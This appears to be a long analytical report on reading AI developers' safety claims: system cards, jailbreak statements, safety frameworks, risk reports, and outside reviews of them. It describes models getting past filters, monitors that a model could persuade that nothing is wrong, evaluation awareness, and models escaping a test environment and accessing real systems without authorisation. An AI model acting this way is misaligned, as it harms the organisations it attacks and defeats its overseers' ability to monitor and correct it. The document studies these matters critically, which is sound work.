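Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. It tested the model as an agent in Claude Code, its coding product, and in computer-use settings, where a model operates a screen much as a person would. Anthropic states that these tests ran without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with security tasks that were harmless or dual-use (useful for both defence and attack), and it refused malicious requests least often.

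Those two results may have one cause. Suppose a model refuses every request that looks more suspicious than some cut-off. If training raises the cut-off, the model will help with more legitimate work and more attacks, without getting better or worse at telling them apart. The results for Opus 5.5 fit this explanation but do not establish it. Moving a cut-off would not produce what OpenAI claims for Astra, a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

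Given the Opus 5.5 agent tests, a builder should rely less on the model's own refusals than on those of earlier Claude models, particularly if its product gives the model a command line. This comparison does not show how often a finished product would carry out a malicious task. A model could rank last with a refusal rate of 98% or 60%, so the builder needs the rate as well as the ranking. Anthropic's production filters would probably stop some of the tasks that got through in the tests, and the builder's own tools might make others easier.

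Anthropic's statement that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak concerns a different configuration, Opus 5.5 with cyber safeguards, and refers to attempts to get past those safeguards. A company that uses the model with the same safeguards running can count this as evidence about part of its own product. A vetted security firm with looser filters cannot. Nor can a firm worried about an employee using an agent to track a colleague's movements, because cyber filters are not designed to detect that.

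Both statements can be true, because a model may agree to attack a server while a filter blocks the request. Together they suggest that Opus 5.5 depends more on its filters in malicious agent tasks than earlier Claude models did, so a configuration without them loses more protection. Anthropic's tests of its first "constitutional classifiers", filters trained on artificial examples generated from written rules, show how large the loss can be. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the filters on, so removing the filters would have let through almost 20 times as many attacks. Anthropic also says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

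The paragraph on agents in the Opus 5.5 card covers another configuration, a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training, which Anthropic used to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. That variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Customers do not get this variant, so the result is weak evidence of what the product would agree to do, but it helps in estimating what an attacker could gain by getting past the model's training.

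Results from ordinary conversations were mixed. Opus 5.5 was slightly worse than Opus 5 at handling single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal drugs. In conversations of several turns, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. The summary's phrase for the whole set, "broadly comparable", is fair as an average, but a company building a tool for private investigators would care much more about the surveillance result. The card helpfully lists the subjects that got worse in the same paragraph as the average.

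Elsewhere the card describes Opus 5.5's safeguards by reference to other models. The cyber safeguards enforce Opus 5's policy and are about as robust as Fable 5.1's, and the biological safeguards are those of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This saves repetition, but a builder has to read several documents to learn what the filters allow. Anthropic's May card for Opus 4.8 was more convenient on at least one subject because it gave cyber results both with and without safeguards. A reader could see what the filters contributed without comparing models.

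One of the best-scoped passages in the Opus 5.5 card is a summary by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of its own tests. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved it. The tests covered five tasks over ten business days of access. METR says it tried to answer two questions: whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. It adds that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that the summary does not assess the model's alignment.

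Those exclusions are easy to lose in a shorter document. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions in its opening testing by METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design. The next sentence reports that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's own alignment audit. Both sentences are accurate, but a hurried reader could conclude that METR had checked the model's alignment.

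### What "no evidence of" a jailbreak covers

"We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" describes the result of a search. It would still be true if a critical jailbreak existed undetected, or if Anthropic had found less severe ones. How reassuring it is depends on how thorough the search was and what "critical" means.

When Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service in the summer of 2026, it released an early draft of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which it was developing with partner organisations. The Fable 5.1 card links to that draft. Anthropic uses "critical" to describe a weakness in the defences, while OpenAI uses it to describe how capable a model is. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A buyer who assumes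 the word means the same thing in both companies' documents will misread them.

Help that a safeguard permits doesn't count as a jailbreak. Alongside the draft scale, Anthropic listed the harms that Fable 5's cyber classifiers are designed to prevent and those they are not. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders need to do and attackers also find useful. The list makes the claim much easier to interpret, because readers can see which attacker successes the jailbreak results would leave out.

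The result of a search for jailbreaks can quickly lose its value, as happened with Fable 5. In June 2026 SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) described how, by 1 July, Anthropic was bringing the model back after a jailbreak technique had led the US government to impose export controls on it. The June statement may well have been true. The technique may not have been universal, and a thousand hours is a small search for a public product, since a thousand people trying for an hour each would match it.

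Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases". That claim is stronger than "no evidence of" because it names an attack and gives a rate, but it is also much narrower because it does not cover other techniques. Anyone relying on it would want to know whether the cases included versions of the attack altered to avoid the classifier.

In a similar statement about capability, the Opus 5.5 card reports that Anthropic saw "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. According to the same paragraph, Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card. The statement therefore covers only novel capabilities, and gives builders no reason to think the model is weak at attacking known kinds of flaw.

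### "Strongest safeguards to date" and other comparisons

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with its "strongest set of safeguards to date". This compares the safeguards with OpenAI's earlier ones, but gives no failure rate or indication of whether they improved as much as the model's capabilities. If a new model is twice as useful to an attacker and its filters let through a third fewer attacks, expected harm rises by about a third even though the safeguards are the strongest yet.

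Such a claim also goes out of date quickly. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 recent cards, lists GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Before Astra's release, OpenAI promised "even stronger safeguards" for it, but had also placed it at a higher level of cyber capability than any earlier model. That level required stronger safeguards, and the ones OpenAI promised may not have been enough.

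The announcement lists the safeguards OpenAI added: training to refuse harmful cyber requests and respect restrictions, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. The refusal training is part of the weights, so it is present wherever the model is deployed, but the monitoring works only where someone can see and interrupt the traffic. Axios reported that OpenAI also warned the safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse, so stronger safeguards could make a defensive security company's product less reliable.

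The same announcement says that tests run afterwards indicate the production safeguards OpenAI had at the time "would have prevented" an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The wording implies that the incident happened in a setting those safeguards did not cover, so the claim concerns a different configuration from the one that failed. It also depends on how well the later tests recreated the incident. The claim offers some reassurance to customers whose traffic passes through the production safeguards, but very little about a setting without them.

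The safeguards behind a claim of "the same safeguards as" another model can change, even though the claim looks firmer than a superlative. In August 2026 Anthropic cut blocks by Fable 5's biology filters by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Most of the lost blocks may have been mistakes, in which case the product became more useful with little loss of safety, but the percentage doesn't measure the rate at which harmful requests now get through. Weeks later the Fable 5.1 card said that the new model had the biological safeguards Anthropic had "deployed with Claude Fable 5". A reader can't tell from that sentence alone whether Anthropic meant the June version or the August one.

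System cards can change after publication, just as filters can. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card in June, Anthropic revised the card's description of one safeguard and recorded the change in a log at the front. A builder who had saved the first version would have been relying on an outdated description, but the log made the change easy to find.

Related models can differ in the same way. Opus 5.5 has the biological safeguards of the Fable models. Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model released six days later, has cyber safeguards like those of the most capable models but uses the biology safeguards of an earlier Sonnet, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). A company that switches its product from Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 to save money can no longer rely on the biology claim made for Opus 5.5.

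The model named in a request may not be the one that answers. At launch, Fable 5 handed requests in sensitive areas such as biology and cybersecurity to the less capable Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of sessions never triggered this fallback. In the rest, Opus 4.8 supplied part of the answer, and those sessions were concentrated in the subjects where safety claims matter most. For a medical or security product, the share of sessions that trigger the fallback could be far above 5%.

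### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed a limit on its safeguards in a post called "Helping people when they need it most", published the day the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long time it might give an answer that went against its safeguards.

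The August 2025 admission changed how people should read OpenAI's earlier results. Readers now knew that a refusal rate measured on single messages, which had seemed to describe ChatGPT in general, might not hold for the hundredth message of a conversation. The tests and the model had not changed. Conversation length had always been part of the configuration, but no one had stated it as a condition.

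OpenAI specified that the protection weakens as conversations get longer and gave a realistic example, so its statement was more useful than a general warning that no safeguard is perfect. It did not say how many messages it takes for the protection to weaken, or by how much. Builders need those numbers because they often decide how long a conversation can get. One company may start a new conversation after every question, while another keeps months of history so that its assistant seems to remember the user.

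More recent cards also test conversations of several turns, and their results show that no simple correction can convert a short-conversation score into a long-conversation one. Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single harmful requests but about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Whether Opus 5.5 did better or worse depended on the subject. A hospital whose patients return to the same conversation for weeks would have to test conversations of that length, on the subjects its patients raise.

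## What safety frameworks and risk reports claim

A system card reports how a new model did in tests. The developer uses its frontier safety framework to decide whether those results justify a release. Under the framework, the developer sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, tests the model against it, chooses safeguards to match the result, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and releases the model or holds it back.

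Anthropic used these steps to reach its claim about novel biological weapons. Mythos 5.1 did not reach the threshold, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with filters because the model could still help make known weapons.

A critic can accept the tests but reject the threshold. Anthropic reworded this threshold between its February and August 2026 risk reports, and it now covers only whether a model replaces scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls that a reasonable main scenario but worries about other ways a model could help. He also expects a developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed one even if it technically hasn't. Readers told that a model is "below the threshold" therefore need to know which version the developer used.

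### Which deployments the frameworks cover

A framework governs what the developer does, so it affects resellers and builders only through the developer's decisions. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, those decisions include how a model is released. OpenAI must assess new frontier models and important agents, and must reassess an existing model if its deployment conditions change enough to make the earlier assessment inapplicable. OpenAI's examples of such changes include enabling fine-tuning and releasing the weights, but not resale through another company's cloud, although a cloud with different filters could also make the earlier assessment inapplicable.

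OpenAI's decision to offer fine-tuning can lead to a new assessment, but a hospital's decision to fine-tune the model does not. To account for scaffolds built by others, OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities with the best scaffolds it has at the time. Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind similarly gives models scaffolding and other aids during tests so that the results are also relevant to systems others are likely to build. Such tests can support claims about a model's capabilities in products with weaker scaffolds than the testers used. That support weakens as builders' tools improve, and the tests do not support claims about how the model behaves in those products.

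Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with resale more directly. If a model needed the policy's stronger safeguards, Anthropic had to document how the model would meet the same standard in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ. Version 3.0 followed in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic now relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk. It makes those judgements in risk reports, which cover all its models. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must discuss how that model affects the last report.

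Anthropic can also change the policy at any time. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy relies mainly on trust. The risk report is therefore the better source for what Anthropic claims about deployments it does not run.

### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's models as of 15 July and covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section concentrates on Mythos 5 and on "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*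 (2026), so part of the assessment concerns a model that is not available to customers.

Anthropic defines misalignment narrowly, as something in a model's processing that could influence the output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Honest mistakes do not count. Anthropic assesses only catastrophic harm from misalignment and examines eight routes to it, such as a model sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code for later models to use, escaping with its own weights, or undermining decisions in a major government. The assessment therefore excludes a hospital chatbot that mistakenly invents a symptom, even if it misleads many patients.

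Within those limits, Anthropic makes eight numbered claims.

| Claim | What it concerns | Anthropic's confidence | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat Anthropic's oversight | Models are "unlikely" to have them | Models are poor at hiding their reasoning and actions in tests |
| **2** | Expected harm from known misalignment | "Low" | The misbehaviour Anthropic has seen served the assigned task |
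| **3** | Unknown, severe misalignment across a broad range of inputs | "Very unlikely" | Earlier models, the training process and alignment tests |
| **4** | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | "Low", with less confidence than Claim 3 | Similar evidence, which is weaker for rare behaviour |
| **5** | Preventing catastrophe from the misalignment in Claims 2 and 4 | "Likely" | Monitoring should catch repeated attempts |
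| **6** | Preventing catastrophe from the misalignment in Claim 3 | "Somewhat likely" | Anthropic relies more on this misalignment being absent |
| **7** | Whether the threat modelling covers enough | "Sufficient" | The eight routes are the ones Anthropic could identify |
| **8** | Misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | "Low" risk | It is hard to do undetected, and few people have a motive |

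Claims 2 to 6 fit into a formula. Anthropic divides the risk from naturally arising misalignment into known (*K*), unknown and pervasive (*P*), and unknown and context-dependent (*C*). For each kind it multiplies the probability *p* that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm *h* if it does, and the fraction *u* of that harm that nobody prevents:

*R* = *p*ₖ*h*ₖ*u*ₖ + *p*ₚ*h*ₚ*u*ₚ + *p*꜀*h*꜀*u*꜀

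Known misalignment has a high *p*, because Anthropic has already observed it, so that part of the risk is low only if the harm is small or safeguards stop most of it. For pervasive misalignment, a low risk estimate depends mostly on a very low *p*. Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition and supplies none of the values. He also rejects Claim 6, because if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it, and a company that misses a problem is unlikely to have prevented the damage. In the formula, *u*ₚ has to be estimated for a world in which Claim 3 is already wrong and the monitoring is probably worse than Anthropic thinks.

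Claim 1 matters most, because Anthropic often argues that it would have seen signs of dangerous misalignment if there were any, and it acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities. For example, Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments, two of which make this misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely", and combines them into "very unlikely". Combining weaker arguments is reasonable if they fail independently. Two checks that each miss a dangerous model one time in five will then both miss it only one time in 25, but they will still both miss it one time in five if the same covert ability defeats both.

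In Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a model causing harm inside the company would probably have to try many times. It argues that many of these attempts would happen where monitors could see them, that a monitor would catch at least one, and that staff would then respond. A monitor that catches one attempt in ten has about a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30 independent attempts. But if the model can persuade the monitor that nothing is wrong, the monitor may be no more likely to catch at least one of 30 attempts than to catch a single attempt.

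### Harm from customers' use, and the limitations

Claim 5.4 covers other companies' use of the models. Anthropic asserts that catastrophic harm from external usage, through known or context-dependent misalignment, is unlikely compared with harm from internal usage, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". For internal usage, it says mitigation is "likely". The heading of Claim 5 also says "likely", so someone who read only the eight headings would overestimate Anthropic's confidence about its customers' deployments.

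Anthropic considers external use less risky than its own because external use is probably lower in volume and more conservative. Both could change while the model stays the same, for example if customers began to let agents run for days with access to important systems. The claim is also only relative, so external use could become more dangerous and still be the smaller risk if internal use became more dangerous too.

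The protections also differ. An appendix on internal use describes automated scans of stored transcripts, isolated environments, classifiers that block actions, and reviews of code changes. A customer's own scaffold may have none of these, and Anthropic does not see the traffic on some cloud routes. These differences probably explain the weaker wording. They are also a good reason for a company that gives Claude broad access to its systems to set up its own monitoring.

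Anthropic lists four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as developers scale them up. Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Models may also be better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, than Anthropic thinks. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass tests and still misbehave in a customer's product.

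Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them considerably, particularly if the model is dangerous. He points out that the context in "context-dependent" could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Anthropic has some evidence from interpretability methods, which he finds partly reassuring. The disagreement matters more to customers than to Anthropic's staff, because pre-release tests may be the only evidence a customer has.

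### The July incidents and the change to "low"

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, based on evidence from its own safety tests.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the test environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models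 accessed real systems in tests*, attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner, Irregular.

Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. It was relying on another company's test environment to be isolated, but had not checked that it was. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on this one layer of defence. Anthropic had been monitoring its internal coding agents for months, but it usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. Coverage was weakest for evaluations run by third parties.

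The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If runs were independent, a developer examining 3,000 of them at random would have an 88% chance of finding no incidents. The runs were not fully independent, since four of the six were attempts at the same exercise, but a sample of that size could still easily miss something this rare. Mowshowitz is harsher, pointing out that Claim 5 depends on Anthropic noticing when a model does something seriously wrong, and that here Anthropic noticed only after another company's disclosure prompted a search.

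In the August report, Anthropic took the incidents into account and concluded that its claims still supported a rating of "very low" for naturally arising misalignment, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agrees with the result but points out that Claim 8 would have required it anyway. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts, so the section as a whole could not have supported "very low" if "low" means the same thing throughout.

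Anthropic later corrected its account of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that the systems they were attacking were simulated. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their own statements. It also found a fourth incident, in records that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

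The false assumption about the internet therefore explains how the models reached real systems, but only part of why they kept going. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. It is hard to infer behavior in real use from these figures, because the newer models took such actions only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true in the recreation.

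For most customers, the main difference is that their models have filters. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate monitor that reads stored reasoning would have missed one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Repeated attempts do not fix this kind of failure. Anthropic considers the behaviour seen in these incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

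Anthropic has since asked partners that test models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow stricter practices, which are to verify the isolation before every evaluation, monitor runs as they happen and state what is off limits. It also wants those limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may be false. Anthropic says the practices do not apply to customers using models with safeguards, such as Fable 5. In August, it was still developing a companion set for partners with access to Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards.

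The August report also disclosed a failure in Anthropic's own operations. Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its biological-weapons filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That number does not show how many exchanges, if any, involved a dangerous request. A test of the filters cannot show what happened in those exchanges, even though Anthropic controlled the model.

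### METR's review of the research claims

Anthropic's claims about AI research used a numerical threshold of double the pace of progress before AI helped with the work. In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below that threshold. METR saw a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

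METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR made the related objection that the previous edition's February argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automated research.

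METR's own estimate for October was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so it supports "may have crossed" better than "has crossed" or "has not". Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read the report and Anthropic's policy as meaning that the threshold had already been crossed.

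Outsiders have limited ways to settle this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, so readers can compare them with Anthropic's, but they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

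METR had less information when it reviewed the misalignment claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in an argument, but they would have no independent way to discover that a test environment was connected to the internet.

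On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. The policy allows it to reach that conclusion from either observed or expected acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It could therefore declare the threshold met without conceding that its August statement had been wrong.

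### OpenAI's safety cases

In the same month, OpenAI introduced safety cases, or written safety arguments, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also began to require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Google DeepMind was already using safety cases, and the format helped outside reviewers of its scheming case pick out the assumption about stealth and challenge it.

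OpenAI finishes its last review before most people building on a model have chosen their tools and instructions, so its safety case can only make assumptions about those choices or limit its conclusion to certain ones. If OpenAI argues that a model is safe to release because classifiers screen every request and staff can suspend an account, the argument could cover ChatGPT and much of the API. For it to cover a cloud reseller, the reseller would have to show that it runs equivalent classifiers and can suspend accounts. Nobody could guarantee either safeguard for downloaded weights.

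## What outside checks of the published claims found

Outsiders have begun to check the system cards, frameworks and risk reports that developers write about their own models. Most of these checks compare a company's conclusions with the evidence it published, and a few question the models directly. They have found that developers sometimes leave out evidence readers need, draw conclusions that their published evidence does not support, or disclose bad results beneath reassuring summaries. A builder can ask for missing evidence and read further to find a buried result, but has to treat an unsupported claim as narrower than its wording.

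### Missing evidence

Missing evidence is the most common failure. Outside reviewers checked five developers' documents closely for it and found it in all five. They also found it in 18 of 20 other evaluation reports that they scored more briefly.

Three of the five documents date from spring 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers looked only at benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge and used STREAM, a reporting checklist they had helped to write. It covers, for example, how many questions a test contains, which safeguards the developer left on and how human experts perform. Two of the researchers usually scored each test separately, and all three then settled disagreements. They also invited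 the companies to object.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met by at least one report, in full or in part, and no report met the other seven. No developer gave a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what results would have changed its conclusion. Individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met five of 19.

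Some of these omissions change how the results look. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

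OpenAI's report gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, the same score of 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement. OpenAI had not ignored advice to use the harder version, because SecureBio recommended it only after OpenAI had published the report.

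These results probably make the industry look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published a lot. Some others had released too little to score. However, all three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the developers could not have been following it. The study also leaves out red-teaming and trials that measure how much a model helps people, which may have been better documented.

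A wider sample of earlier reports had similar gaps. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from October 2023 to February 2025 on nine items, with 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The average score was 0.86. Thirteen reports gave no information about the evaluators' access to the model or their resources, and 17 gave none about who chose or paid the evaluators. Those 17 include all seven reports by outside bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute, so an independent report can have the same gaps as a developer's. The scores measure reporting, not the quality of the work, so a team that explained why nobody had reviewed its tests could still get full marks for the item on review.

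The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, also found less openness, with the average score falling from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall may be because the 2025 edition added indicators and companies, including DeepSeek and xAI. The index also covers subjects such as training data, so a company can raise its score without giving better evidence that its model is safe.

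Later cards filled some of the gaps. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 gave cyber results with and without safeguards, and its September card for Opus 5.5 included METR's own account of what it had and had not tested. But later cards have not always been more detailed. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 was about 60 pages long, while its cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were 5 and 27 pages.

Even the long GPT-5 system card covered its subjects unevenly. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026), in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, identified 74 claims in the card and inferred from them 22 requirements that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet. Two annotators picked out the claims, and a third expert helped settle disagreements. Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned chemical and biological capabilities. Only one, a result on a bias benchmark,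 supported the requirement that GPT-5 be fair, and OpenAI did not define fairness. On emotional dependence, OpenAI described research it intended to do but gave no evidence about how the model behaved. In the same month that it published the card, OpenAI disclosed that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

OpenAI made a fuller case about biological weapons than about chemical weapons, where it relied on a single threshold assessment and its safeguards. Those safeguards supplied half of all the evidence on weapons, so a company that ran the same model without them would lose that half. This dependence is hard to see in the card's running text.

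Khuu and colleagues reconstructed the 22 requirements themselves, and some are doubtful. One is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI's framework tracks that ability as a danger. They also studied only one card in this depth, so their counts do not show how common such gaps are.

Outsiders may be unable to reproduce published results for newer models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compared Anthropic's June 2026 card with four of its earlier cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that several of Anthropic's strongest results depended on internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or configurations that the public API does not offer. It found similar practices at the other two companies. Simula credited Anthropic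 with disclosing more than they did about competing models and about test questions that had leaked into training data, but noted that Anthropic had stopped giving some details about such leaks.

Fable 5's filters also interfered with independent testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the API refused flagged questions. Testers could count a refusal as a failure or let the less capable Opus 4.8 answer instead. In tests before the launch, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks. A score that includes those answers measures the product rather than the capabilities of Fable 5's weights alone. People without special access could not test Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

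### Results that do not support the conclusion

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had concluded about biological and cyber misuse. He found that the companies usually did not explain why their results, many of them strong, indicated safety. He argued that more disclosure would not fix a developer's reasoning.

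| Developer and subject | Conclusion | Published result | What the developer did not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, biology** | Its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known threats, but not there yet | o3 matched or beat experts on three of four tests and did well on the other | How the scores translate into help for a novice |
| **Google DeepMind, biology** | Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently get people through the key stages | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | How the scores compare with human performance |
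| **Anthropic, biology** | Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold | Various scores, generally lower than Opus 4's | Which tests decided the matter |
| **OpenAI, cyber** | Its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges | Its Deep Research system solved 70% | What score would have been high enough |
| **Google DeepMind, cyber** | Its models lacked dangerous abilities | Low scores | Where the threshold lay |
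| **Anthropic, cyber** | It had ruled out dangerous abilities | On simulated networks, Opus 4 did "generally" better than a model that had passed two of three | Why that result was low enough |

Google DeepMind's cyber claim holds up best, because Stein-Perlman accepts that the scores were low enough to suggest the conclusion. In the other cases, the results do not prove that the models were dangerous. A model that answers questions about laboratory protocols better than an expert may still be unable to guide a novice through the work. A developer could make that argument and say what evidence would refute it, but these developers mostly left readers to guess at it. Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4 also did not rule out dangerous abilities in Sonnet 4, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have them, and a somewhat weaker model might too.

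Stein-Perlman argued that the scores were often too low because developers had not drawn out the models' full abilities. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on some AI research tasks where METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then allowed for several attempts and got about 0.72. Real users can often make several attempts too and choose the one that worked.

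His most extreme example came from Meta. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model still lacked dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct, but it was an overclaim because the original tests had not ruled those abilities out.

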